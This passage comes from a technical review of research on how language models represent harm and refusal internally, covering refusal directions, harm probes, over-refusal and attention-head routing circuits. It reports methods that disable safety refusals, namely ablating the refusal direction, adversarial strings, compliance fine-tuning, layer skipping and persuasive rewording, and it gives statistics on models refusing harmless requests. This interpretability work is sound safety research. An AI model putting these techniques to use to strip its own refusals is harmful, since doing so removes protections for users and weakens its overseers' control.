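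Activations at the last prompt token also provide some correlational evidence. Arditi and colleagues added a string of text known to defeat refusals in Qwen 1.8B to each of 128 harmful requests. The activation's component along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, but it stayed high when they added a random string of the same length instead. The drop matches the loss of refusals, though they tested only one such string on one small model.

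*CircuitSteer* (2026) argues instead that the state at the last input token reflects how the model encodes the input, not how it computes a refusal. Its method reads the state at the first generated token. It compares the same harmful prompt with and without a system prompt that makes the model comply, so the topic of the request cannot explain any difference. But the model has already chosen the first token when it computes that state, so some of the difference may come from having written "I" in one case and "Sure" in the other. The first-token scores also show that changing the prompt states affects which first token the model chooses.

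Steering with a single direction has so far worked less well in models that reason before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this steering reversed at most 43 percent of refusals when the reasoning trace stayed fixed.

### One direction or several

Models decline requests for many reasons, but Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, requests that leave out necessary information and requests that treat the model as human. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to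 perpendicular.

Steering along these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92 percent in both groups. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, the direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that the model is not human.

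Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen 7B refusing 50 percent of the harmful prompts and 47 percent of the harmless ones, no more than before.

The directions differed much more under ablation. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87.1 percent of refusals in Qwen, 69.5 percent in Llama 3 8B and 81.1 percent in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a single kind mostly stopped far fewer, and in Gemma never more than 14.1 percent. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety-derived direction made safety refusals collapse. This is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, in which removing the general safety direction stopped between 1.8 and 14.1 percent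 of refusals.

A simple calculation shows how steering could work along any kind's direction while ablation needs the mixture. Suppose each kind's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to that kind, with all the parts equally long and perpendicular to each other. Any two of these directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what Joad and colleagues observed. Steering by the same amount along any of them increases the shared part equally. Removing one of them from a state that contains only the shared part takes away only half of that part, because the direction is only partly aligned with it. Averaging 11 such directions makes the unique parts small relative to the shared one, so removing the average takes away eleven twelfths. Arditi and colleagues also averaged over many kinds of harm, which would have favoured a shared part too.

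Joad and colleagues found independent signs that different refusals have something in common inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state down into a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while others appeared only with particular topics or styles.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) measured how many dimensions are needed to control refusal reliably. For refusals that come from safety training, one was enough, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with Joad and colleagues' finding that nearly any refusal direction works, because Joad and colleagues counted only whether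 the model refused, while Wang and Miehling tried to capture the full range of variation.

Refusal also doesn't seem to depend on a single layer. The replication on Llama 3.1 8B identified layer 12 as the best source of a direction, as Arditi and colleagues had for Llama 3 8B. Removing that direction at all 32 layers stopped refusals 97 percent of the time. Removing a different direction at each layer, taken from that same layer, also had a 97 percent success rate, and skipping layer 12 gave 98 percent.

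The replication's author concludes that refusal is redundant across layers, but skipping one layer is a weak test of this, because the directions still removed at the layers just before and after it are probably very similar. Success rates under greedy decoding may also fail to show a difference. A refusal score based on the model's output probabilities fell to −3.67 with the layer 12 direction but only to −0.98 with the separate directions, so sampled replies might have contained more refusals in the second case.

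### Other languages and other architectures

If the refusal direction represented particular English words, it should fail in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Before they changed the direction, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba.

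Changing a refusal direction measured in English increased compliance in every language tested. Changing directions measured in German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to close to or above 90 percent wherever the models had previously refused reliably. Refusals open with different words in these languages, so the direction cannot simply represent an English opening. It could still reflect the style of the requests, since translation preserves much of that style.

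The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English. The researchers measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. They argue that weak separation leads to weak refusal. The Yoruba results don't fit this explanation well. Yoruba's score of 0.32 was higher than German's, but the model complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. *Minionese* (2026), another multilingual study, concludes that reliable refusal needs both a clean separation and a large enough component along the refusal direction.

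Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether the refusal direction also exists in models without attention. Their main example was Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters. A state-space model updates a fixed-size summary with each token instead of storing an entry for every earlier token.

They first controlled for wording by filling the same sentence templates with harmful and harmless actions of matched length. A probe that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while a harm probe on the output of Falcon-Mamba's blocks (its equivalent of layers) reached 0.99. This result is much better evidence that a probe can detect content than a high score on AdvBench and Alpaca. The probe on the model's blocks fell to 0.78 on the hardest category of harm when its training data had no examples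 from that category.

Bosco and Srinivasan then ran Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts and calculated the rotation that best aligned their states. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot stretch one model's states to fit the other's. When they paired states from different prompts, a harm probe carried across by the rotation scored only 0.33. With the correct pairing, they carried Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba and removed it. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.5 to 44.0 percent, which is slightly higher than the 41.5 percent they got by removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Removing a random direction gave 9.0 percent, so general damage to the model does not explain the increase.

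The evidence was weaker for RWKV-6, which has a different recurrent design. Removing the transferred direction raised unsafe answers from 3.0 to 54.7 percent, but removing a random direction also raised them, to 32.3 percent.

Some signals of harm in Falcon-Mamba had no effect on refusal. The step size, which controls how strongly each token updates the running summary, predicted harm with an AUROC of 0.95, but holding it constant left refusals unchanged. Amplifying the direction learned by a harm detector also failed to control refusal, although a difference-of-means direction from the same model did control it.

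## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse as two separate signals

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. To tell whether a signal tracks harm or the coming refusal, researchers must therefore look at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues built their study around these cases and concluded that models represent harm and refusal separately, at different positions in the prompt.

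The researchers used AdvBench and JailbreakBench for harmful requests that the models refused. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B refuse nearly everything in those two collections, so the researchers also searched Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, for harmful requests that the models answered. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and how to "sever my employment with a company".

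### Which group the exceptions resemble

At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the states of the refused harmful requests and, separately, those of the accepted harmless requests. They then compared the state h of each exception with both averages:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. A state with a similarity of 0.8 to the first average and 0.6 to the second has s = 0.2, and a positive s means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. A harmful request that the model answered shares its harmfulness with the first group and its outcome with the second, so the sign of s shows whether harmfulness or outcome affects the state more.

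At the last request token, s was on average positive for answered harmful requests and negative for refused harmless ones at most layers of all three models, so the states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last prompt token both signs flipped, and the states grouped by whether the model refused. The flip appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens just before the last request token and all the template tokens. In the middle layers, only the last request token showed the harm pattern in every model for both answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones.

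The model processes both positions while reading the prompt, so it has computed both signals before it chooses the first word of its reply. At the last prompt token, its internal representations of harmful requests it refuses differ from those of harmful requests it answers, which suggests that refusals don't arise only during writing. Part of that difference is inevitable because the top layers at that token already represent the first word of the reply, so the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 provide better evidence.

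Some of the flip between positions could reflect a change in the source of the prompts, because Zhao and colleagues appear to have selected the answered harmful requests separately for each position. For the last request token, they could use requests that the model answered without the template, and AdvBench supplied many of these. For the last prompt token, they needed requests that the model answered with the normal template, and they had to look for these mainly in Sorry-Bench. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench in both cases.

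Latent Guard, a classifier they built from the same formula, offers a check without this problem. It averages s over all layers at the last request token and labels a request harmful if the average is positive. The table gives the share of exceptions that it labelled correctly. These exceptions all come from the normal template.

| Model | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused |
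|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In all three models, the harmless requests that were refused mostly had states closer to the harmless group. The harmful requests that were answered had states clearly closer to the harmful group only in Llama 2. In the other two models, more than four in ten had states closer to the harmless group, so the models may have answered some of them because they did not detect the harm. Some of these requests may also be only mildly harmful. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, flagged only 37.3 percent of those answered by Llama 3 and 59.4 percent of those answered by Qwen2.

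### What the template tokens add

Zhao and colleagues looked for a refusal signal in the template because the models refused less often without it. But all three models still refused most harmful requests without the template, which counts against a clean split between a harm signal in the request and a refusal signal in the template. The state at the last request token is the same with or without the template, because later tokens can't change it. Without the template, the model predicts the first word of its reply from that state. So the state that serves as a harm signal in the cluster analysis was usually also enough to start a refusal, unless the refusals began later in the reply.

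This may be because the last request token already holds a weaker refusal signal alongside the harm signal, or because the upper layers can turn a harm signal into "Sorry" at whichever position comes last. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that models may mix the harm and refusal signals in ways they did not examine.

A later study, *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that refusal is readable before the end of the template. At the last prompt token, probes trained to predict refusal had an AUROC of 0.998 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.990 for Qwen3 8B. At the end of the user's turn, before the marker that opens the reply, the AUROCs were 0.988 and 0.981. In the early and middle layers, probes at the earlier position did slightly better.

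As with the probe in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a harm signal alone probably couldn't score this high. In the study's test data, Llama refused every harmful request and 17 percent of the harmless ones. If the probe's data had the same rates and equal numbers of both kinds, a probe that detected harm perfectly would score only about 0.93 at predicting refusal. For Qwen it would score about 0.96, which is closer to the probe's actual score. At least in Llama, the state at the end of the user's turn seems to contain information about the coming refusal beyond whether the request is harmful.

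In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a compatible view of the template. They argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region when making safety-related decisions, which they call template-anchored safety alignment. They report that it is widespread among safety-trained models, that it helps explain why some attacks succeed, and that detaching the safety mechanism from the template is a promising defence. The claim that models rely heavily on the template is weaker than the claim that the refusal signal exists only there, and it fits the remaining refusals better.

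### Adding the harmfulness direction

The clusters only describe the model's state, so Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction to test whether the harm signal affects anything. They used a difference of means, as Arditi and colleagues did for the refusal direction, but measured it at the last token of the request.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests at one layer at a time. In Llama 3, refusals peaked at 94 percent when they added it at layer 9. Adding a refusal direction measured at the last prompt token raised refusals to 100 percent at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to produce a refusal.

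None of the three models gives strong evidence from both its harm clusters and its response to steering. Llama 2 had the sharpest clusters but responded weakly to steering along the harmfulness direction, while Llama 3 responded strongly but had blurred clusters.

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.57 to the states of refused requests and −0.14 to those of accepted requests. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions separate, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports the same structure in five model families.

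However, two directions can differ this much without representing two concepts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed two directions in each of four small chat models from the same harmful and harmless prompts. One direction used the highest value of each number in the model's state across the prompt's tokens, and the other used the state at the last prompt token only. Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99 when the state was read the same way, yet the two lay about 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.3). Changing how the state was read was enough to produce this gap. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe doesn't isolate a unique feature.

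### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction normally makes the model refuse, so the reply can't show whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed reply inversion, a four-step task in which a request that seems more harmful should get a more agreeable answer.

1. They insert a request after the words "User wants to".
2. They add a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
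3. They change the model's state along one of the two directions while it processes this prompt.
4. They check whether the answer has flipped.

Without any change, the model should answer "No" for the question about killing the lights and "Certainly" for a request that is really dangerous. "No" is the sort of word that goes with refusing and "Certainly" the sort that goes with complying, so harm and refusal now pull the answer in opposite directions. The results for Qwen2 were:

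| Request | Change to the state | Usual answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | "No" | Often "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | "No" | Mostly still "No" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | "Certainly" | Often "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | "Certainly" | Mostly still "Certainly" |

Llama 3 behaved the same way, though the question had to be worded differently. Models of this size sometimes responded to the request inside the question instead of answering the question itself.

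This is stronger evidence than a pair of good probes, because two probes can both score 99 percent while detecting the same property in different ways. If the harmfulness direction were just a weaker refusal direction, adding it should push the answer towards "No", but the answer moves to "Certainly". General damage to the model is also unlikely to change "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests and "Certainly" to "No" for harmful ones.

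The evidence about the refusal direction is less direct, because the answer stays the same in both of its rows, as it would if the direction had no effect. But subtracting the direction from harmless requests did tend to produce "Certainly", so it evidently has some effect in this task. That effect looks more like a shift between negative and affirmative words than a change in how harmful the request seems.

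#### Where and when the directions act

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They did not intervene on the question, the template or the reply, so the change could affect the answer only through what later tokens retrieved from those earlier positions. Intervening on only this part of the prompt was enough to reverse the answer. This goes further than the usual refusal experiments, which also alter the reply's positions, although the reply here is a single word.

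The order of the tokens also helps with an earlier doubt, that a model asked to judge a request may compute something it doesn't compute when simply asked to answer it. The researchers measured the harmfulness direction on ordinary requests with no question attached. When a question is attached, it comes after the request, and attention works only backwards, so the question can't have influenced the states at the request's tokens. The model makes its judgement later, but it does so using a kind of information that it produces whether or not anyone asks for a judgement.

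The researchers had to add the refusal direction to every input token, as described earlier, so the two directions acted in different places, which could account for part of the contrast between them. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues removes this difference. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of several positions, up to the last prompt token, and added each one only to the tokens before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last request token was the most effective at turning "No" into "Certainly". Directions from later positions may suit the tokens before the question less well, but the result agrees with the cluster analysis about where harm is most evident.

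#### One harmfulness direction or many

The single harmfulness direction is an average over different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the same category's refusal direction.

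The differences affected the results of the inversion task. The researchers took harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and subtracted one category's direction at a time. At the best layer, subtracting the direction for either the requests' own category or adult content made Qwen2 answer "No" for all of the requests. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32 percent, and subtracting the average over all categories did so for 52 percent.

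This may be why Latent Guard fails on unfamiliar material. Using Qwen2's states, it caught 21.5 percent of the sexual content in an OpenAI moderation test set. After the researchers added a few such examples to the harmful group, it caught 94.1 percent. The harm signal at the last request token thus has the same limitation as the probes discussed earlier.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

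Over-refusal is a useful test of whether the two signals are separate. If they are, a harmless request that the model refuses should produce a low harm signal and a high refusal signal. The refused XSTest requests in Zhao and colleagues' study fit this pattern in all three models. If the model doesn't represent such a request as harmful, something else about the request must raise the refusal signal.

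Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute refusals of harmless requests to training. Harmful training examples also contain harmless phrasing, which the model may learn to associate with refusal. To isolate these "refusal triggers", the researchers had GPT-4o remove the openly harmful words from training examples and keep the rest. The models' internal states were closer to those for the triggers on harmless requests they refused than on harmless requests they answered. If models do learn this association, they could refuse a request because of its wording without recognising any harm.

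A result in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) fits Zhao and colleagues' account less well. Over-refused requests overlapped with answered requests along a general refusal direction at layer 11, whereas they grouped with refused requests in Zhao and colleagues' analysis. Maskey and colleagues measured positions along a single direction, while Zhao and colleagues compared whole states with the averages of two groups. Both results could hold if over-refusals depend partly on directions other than the general one.

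Miao and colleagues put a sentence expressing either calm or distress in front of each request and left the request itself unchanged. When the user claimed to "feel level", for instance, Qwen3 wrote a story about a character who uses heroin, but it refused when the user claimed to "feel powerful anxiety". Distress raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.19 to 21.35 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.25 to 22.91 percent in Qwen3 8B. The test used only 128 harmless requests per model, so the increase in Llama amounts to about five requests.

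The distressed wording also moved the state at the last prompt token towards refusal and made first words that begin a refusal more probable, so the emotional effect was present before the reply began. It is less certain that the effect bypassed the harm signal, because Miao and colleagues measured refusal and not harm. A human rater and GPT-4o found that the added sentences did not make any of 64 sampled requests harmful, but the models may still have represented some of them as harmful. Drug use can look riskier when the person asking is in distress, and the refusals that Miao and colleagues print recommend professional help.

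They also tried to undo the shift by editing the state at one layer for the last prompt token, then letting the model write normally. With a strong edit, the refusal rate for distressed harmless requests fell to 7.29 percent in both models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero in Llama and rose from 0.52 to 2.08 percent in Qwen. Editing a single prompt position can therefore change whether the model refuses a harmless request while leaving most refusals of harmful requests in place.

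But the strong edit was 20 times the size of the estimated emotional shift in Llama and 10 times in Qwen. An edit of the estimated size lowered refusals by only 2.60 percentage points in Llama and 4.94 in Qwen, and a random edit of the same size lowered them by 1.82 points in each model. The experiment shows that the last prompt token can control over-refusal, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimated shift causes the emotional refusals.

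### Harm signals in models that no longer refuse

If the harm and refusal signals are separate, removing refusal should leave the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests outside those examples, but the harm signal at the last token of the request hardly changed.

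Part of the refusal signal also survived the retraining. Zhao and colleagues took the retrained model's states at the last prompt token and computed the difference between harmful requests it now answered and harmless ones it had always answered. Adding this difference to other harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. The model answered both groups of requests, so if the state at that token reflected only whether it would refuse, the groups shouldn't differ along a direction that causes refusal. Without erasing the difference, the retraining seems to have stopped it from leading to a refusal.

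Llorente-Saguer tested the same prediction on more models, all of them small. He compared three versions of models from four families: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model whose refusal direction others had removed using Arditi and colleagues' method. The main comparison covered models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated new harmful prompts from new harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.982. The versions without the refusal direction scored within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models.

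If the removal worked as intended, these altered models answer harmful and harmless requests alike, so a probe that separates the two can't be relying on a coming refusal. It could still rely on how the requests are written. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench request ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction did. Final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed it before fitting anything. The direction he then fitted also separated HarmBench requests from the alarming but harmless requests in XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.979, although these collections differ in style as well as in harm.

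Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero. The model's moral judgements of described situations stayed about the same, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions. So the model could still use moral distinctions in its answers when it no longer refused. However, the unaltered model refused only a quarter of the test requests, and judging a situation is not quite the same task as recognising a harmful request.

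Attacks on unmodified models can affect either signal. Zhao and colleagues found that some adversarial prompts lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal too, so that the request resembled a harmless one even at the last request token. In Llama 2, Latent Guard caught all of the successful prompts that used the other two attack methods, but only 41.6 percent of the successful persuasive prompts.

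Refusals can also fail without an attack, and often do in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes these failures to models recognising harm but not acting on it. That would explain the earlier results for Yoruba, in which Llama 3.1 8B complied with most harmful requests even though its internal states separated them fairly clearly from harmless ones.

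## How recognised harm is turned into refusal inside the network

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, refusing takes a further step, which researchers call routing. Training has to connect the harm signal to a refusal, and that connection can be missing or fail. Much of the evidence about routing comes from political censorship, because models respond very differently to the same sensitive questions.

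### Detection, routing and output

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides the process into three stages. Detection means that a linear probe can read a concept from the model's state. Routing is the learned process that maps a detected concept to a kind of response. Output is the response, which may be a refusal, a factual answer or an answer slanted towards an official account. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes the response but leaves detection intact. The stages describe the model's behaviour, and Frank does not claim to have located them in the network.

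Frank tested nine open models on questions that are politically sensitive in China, each paired with a comparable question on another topic. Probes separated the two groups perfectly, but there were so few prompts that probes could also separate prompts about food from prompts about technology, and even groups made by shuffling the labels at random. He therefore trained the probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was 93.8 to 100 percent in eight models, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50 percent accurate on new prompts.

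Models with similar detection scores gave very different replies. Human raters read 32 Chinese-language replies from each of four models whose probes had scored between 93.8 and 99.0 percent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave propaganda in 94 percent of its replies and never refused, while Zhipu's GLM-4 9B answered accurately in 88 percent and refused in 12 percent. Detection alone can't explain this difference. Routing may not explain all of it either, because the models also learned from different text. A related Zhipu model, GLM-Z1 9B, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 18.8 percent of them in Chinese, so it evidently had knowledge that it sometimes withheld.

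Frank also changed the models' states along the difference of means between sensitive and control prompts. Ordinary ablation subtracts a state's component along such a direction once, but he subtracted it α times. In Qwen3 8B, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, a much more drastic change than removing it. Of 96 replies at this strength, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, 20 percent gave a wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate.

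For the other three models in this experiment, the intervention raised accurate replies from 15 to 17 out of 32 and reduced evasive ones from 6 to 4. Frank reports that it removed censorship and produced accurate answers, which suggests a larger effect than these counts show.

These interventions don't establish that detection stayed intact. Frank assumes it did in his definition of routing, and leaves this as a prediction for others to test. His design also makes intact detection less likely, because the direction he altered is the difference between sensitive and control prompts, which is part of what a probe would detect. Qwen's errors suggest that the intervention damaged the model's information about the topic as well as its tendency to refuse.

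Frank's example of detection without any routing is Yi 1.5 9B, which refused no sensitive questions in English and about 6 percent in Chinese. He reports high probe accuracy for it. But he excluded it from his main results because of data problems, and it isn't among the eight models with scores on held-out topics.

### A proposed routing circuit

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Yao and colleagues tried to locate safety behaviour in particular layers. Frank, in *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looked for individual attention heads. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. Qwen3 8B has 1,152 heads.

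Frank proposes this sequence for that model. By layers 15 and 16, the state contains a readable signal that the prompt is politically sensitive. One head in layer 17, which he calls the gate, attends to the sensitive word and writes a vector that starts the routing. Heads in layers 22 and 23 then amplify the push towards refusal. These heads attend mainly to formatting tokens, so they seem to build on what earlier layers have written rather than on the sensitive word itself.

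#### Attribution

Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can split the score of a possible next token into the parts that each head contributed. Frank compared the scores of typical refusal tokens with the score of the first word of an ordinary answer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each head's attribution is

attribution = x · (average refusal vector − answer vector)

Here x is what the head adds at the last prompt token, and the network uses the other two vectors to score those tokens. A positive value means the head pushes directly towards refusal.

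This method misses heads that act through other heads. When Frank used 120 pairs of prompts, the gate contributed less than 1 percent of the total and ranked 292nd. If the gate matters, it must be because of its effect on later layers.

#### Activation interchange

Interchange swaps one head's output between two prompts. In one of Frank's pairs, the first prompt is "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" and the second is the same question about Tiananmen Square. He recorded the start of the model's answer about the Berlin Wall, then measured how much less probable the same words were after the Tiananmen question.

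Suppose the words had an average loss (a measure of improbability) of 1 after the Berlin Wall question and 3 after the Tiananmen question, a gap of 2. If putting the head's Berlin Wall output into the Tiananmen prompt lowered the Tiananmen loss to 2.98, it would close 1 percent of the gap, a share Frank calls the head's necessity. The head's sufficiency is the share of the gap that appears when its Tiananmen output is put into the Berlin Wall prompt.

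Frank ran this test on the ten heads that ranked highest in a preliminary screen. The gate had the strongest combined result, with a necessity of 1.13 percent and a sufficiency of 0.34 percent. None of 10,000 random trials produced a combined value as large. The effect is therefore probably real, but small.

It is less clear that the effect concerns refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall would be improbable after a question about Tiananmen even in a model with no censorship, because it answers the wrong question. A head that only carried the event's name to later positions would close part of the gap, and the gate does attend to the sensitive word. Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen, so most of the pairs involved no refusal.

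#### Knockout

Knockout sets a head's output to zero to see what depends on it. Knocking out the gate made five of the six later heads that Frank examined push less towards refusal, and one push more. On 20 pairs of prompts, it weakened the later heads' contributions by 10.5 percent on average. Knocking out ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, weakened them by 3.9 percent on average and 7.7 percent at most. The later heads therefore depend on the gate more than on a typical head at a similar depth, but most of their contribution remains without it.

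Frank carried out the full analysis on three models:

| Model | Proposed gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Nine other models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, were only screened, without knockout. Their best candidates had necessities of 1.0 to 4.7 percent. Frank says these results suggest where to look but do not show that the models share a circuit.

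The circuit also leaves out much of the network. In Qwen3 8B, the feedforward layers supplied about 23 percent of the direct attribution on varied prompts and about 61 percent on prompts about a single topic. Some of these layers had larger effects than the gate in a related interchange test, though a whole layer is a much bigger component than the gate, which is a single head. Frank hasn't yet worked out what these layers compute.

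#### From internal measures to replies

None of the three methods measures whether the model refuses. Frank tested this separately by altering groups of heads in Phi-4-mini while it answered harmful requests. Human raters judged 33 replies in each condition:

| Heads altered | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
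| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A different group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Phi-4-mini can evidently refuse without its gate. The large drop with ten heads suggests that control of refusal is spread over several layers, but Frank didn't test a random group of ten heads for comparison, so general damage could explain some of the drop. In Gemma, altering heads across several layers reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. For Qwen, he measured the effect of knocking out the gate only inside the network, not on replies.

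A head that isn't necessary for refusal may still be able to trigger it. Phi-4-mini did not refuse a set of 120 harmful requests when their text was disguised. Frank ran the same requests in plain text, recorded the gate's output at the last prompt token, and inserted it at that position in the disguised version. An automated classifier then labelled 58 of the 120 replies as refusals, but nobody checked the labels by hand. If the labels are right, one head's output at one prompt position was often enough to produce a refusal. The same experiment produced no refusals in Qwen, which had refused few of its plain-text prompts.

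### Changing a layer after harm has become readable

The interventions in Frank's first study may have changed how the model detects harm as well as how it responds. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, avoided this problem by changing only layers after the point of detection. They studied models in which some tokens skip some layers to save computation, and a small network replaces each skipped layer.

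A harm probe was trained at each layer on the state at the last prompt token. The layer 16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the layer 20 probe indicated harm.

They then changed whether a single later layer ran during the prompt pass. A change at layer 21 can't affect the prompt states at layer 16, so the probe's reading there is the same in both runs. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one of these, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 ran but wrote it when the layer was skipped. In a seventh combination, running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change.

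These seven cases show that a readable harm signal at layer 16 does not determine the reply. They are weak evidence of how routing normally works, because skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, and because it changed fewer than 4 percent of the refusals. Those few may already have been borderline. Li and Harris don't say which version of the model they used here, but their related experiments used FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama 3 8B.

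In one of those experiments, they made FlexiDepth run all its layers during the prompt pass, during the writing of the reply, or during both. They measured harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest:

| When the skipped layers were restored | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| Prompt pass only | 9.6% | 27.6% |
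| Writing only | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Restoring the prompt pass alone accounts for nearly all the reduction in harmful answers. This experiment confined the change to the prompt pass and measured its effect on complete replies, which experiments on the refusal direction have mostly not done. But the change also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, so part of the reduction came from refusing more in general. Restoring the computation during the reply as well lowered those refusals from 27.6 to 7.2 percent, so that computation still affected the outcome for many harmless requests.

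Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during the prompt pass lowered the rate of harmful answers from 50.0 to 21.9 percent, on what appears to be a set of 32 prompts. Restoring layer 32 made no difference.

Li and Harris also moved a state from one prompt to another. They asked the model for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its layer-16 state at the last prompt token with the state from a request to exploit such flaws. The reply opened by saying that the model couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined the repairs. The swapped-in state added refusal wording without changing the task or preventing help. A random replacement of the same size didn't have this effect, but Li and Harris give only one example.

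### When the answer format leaves no room for a refusal

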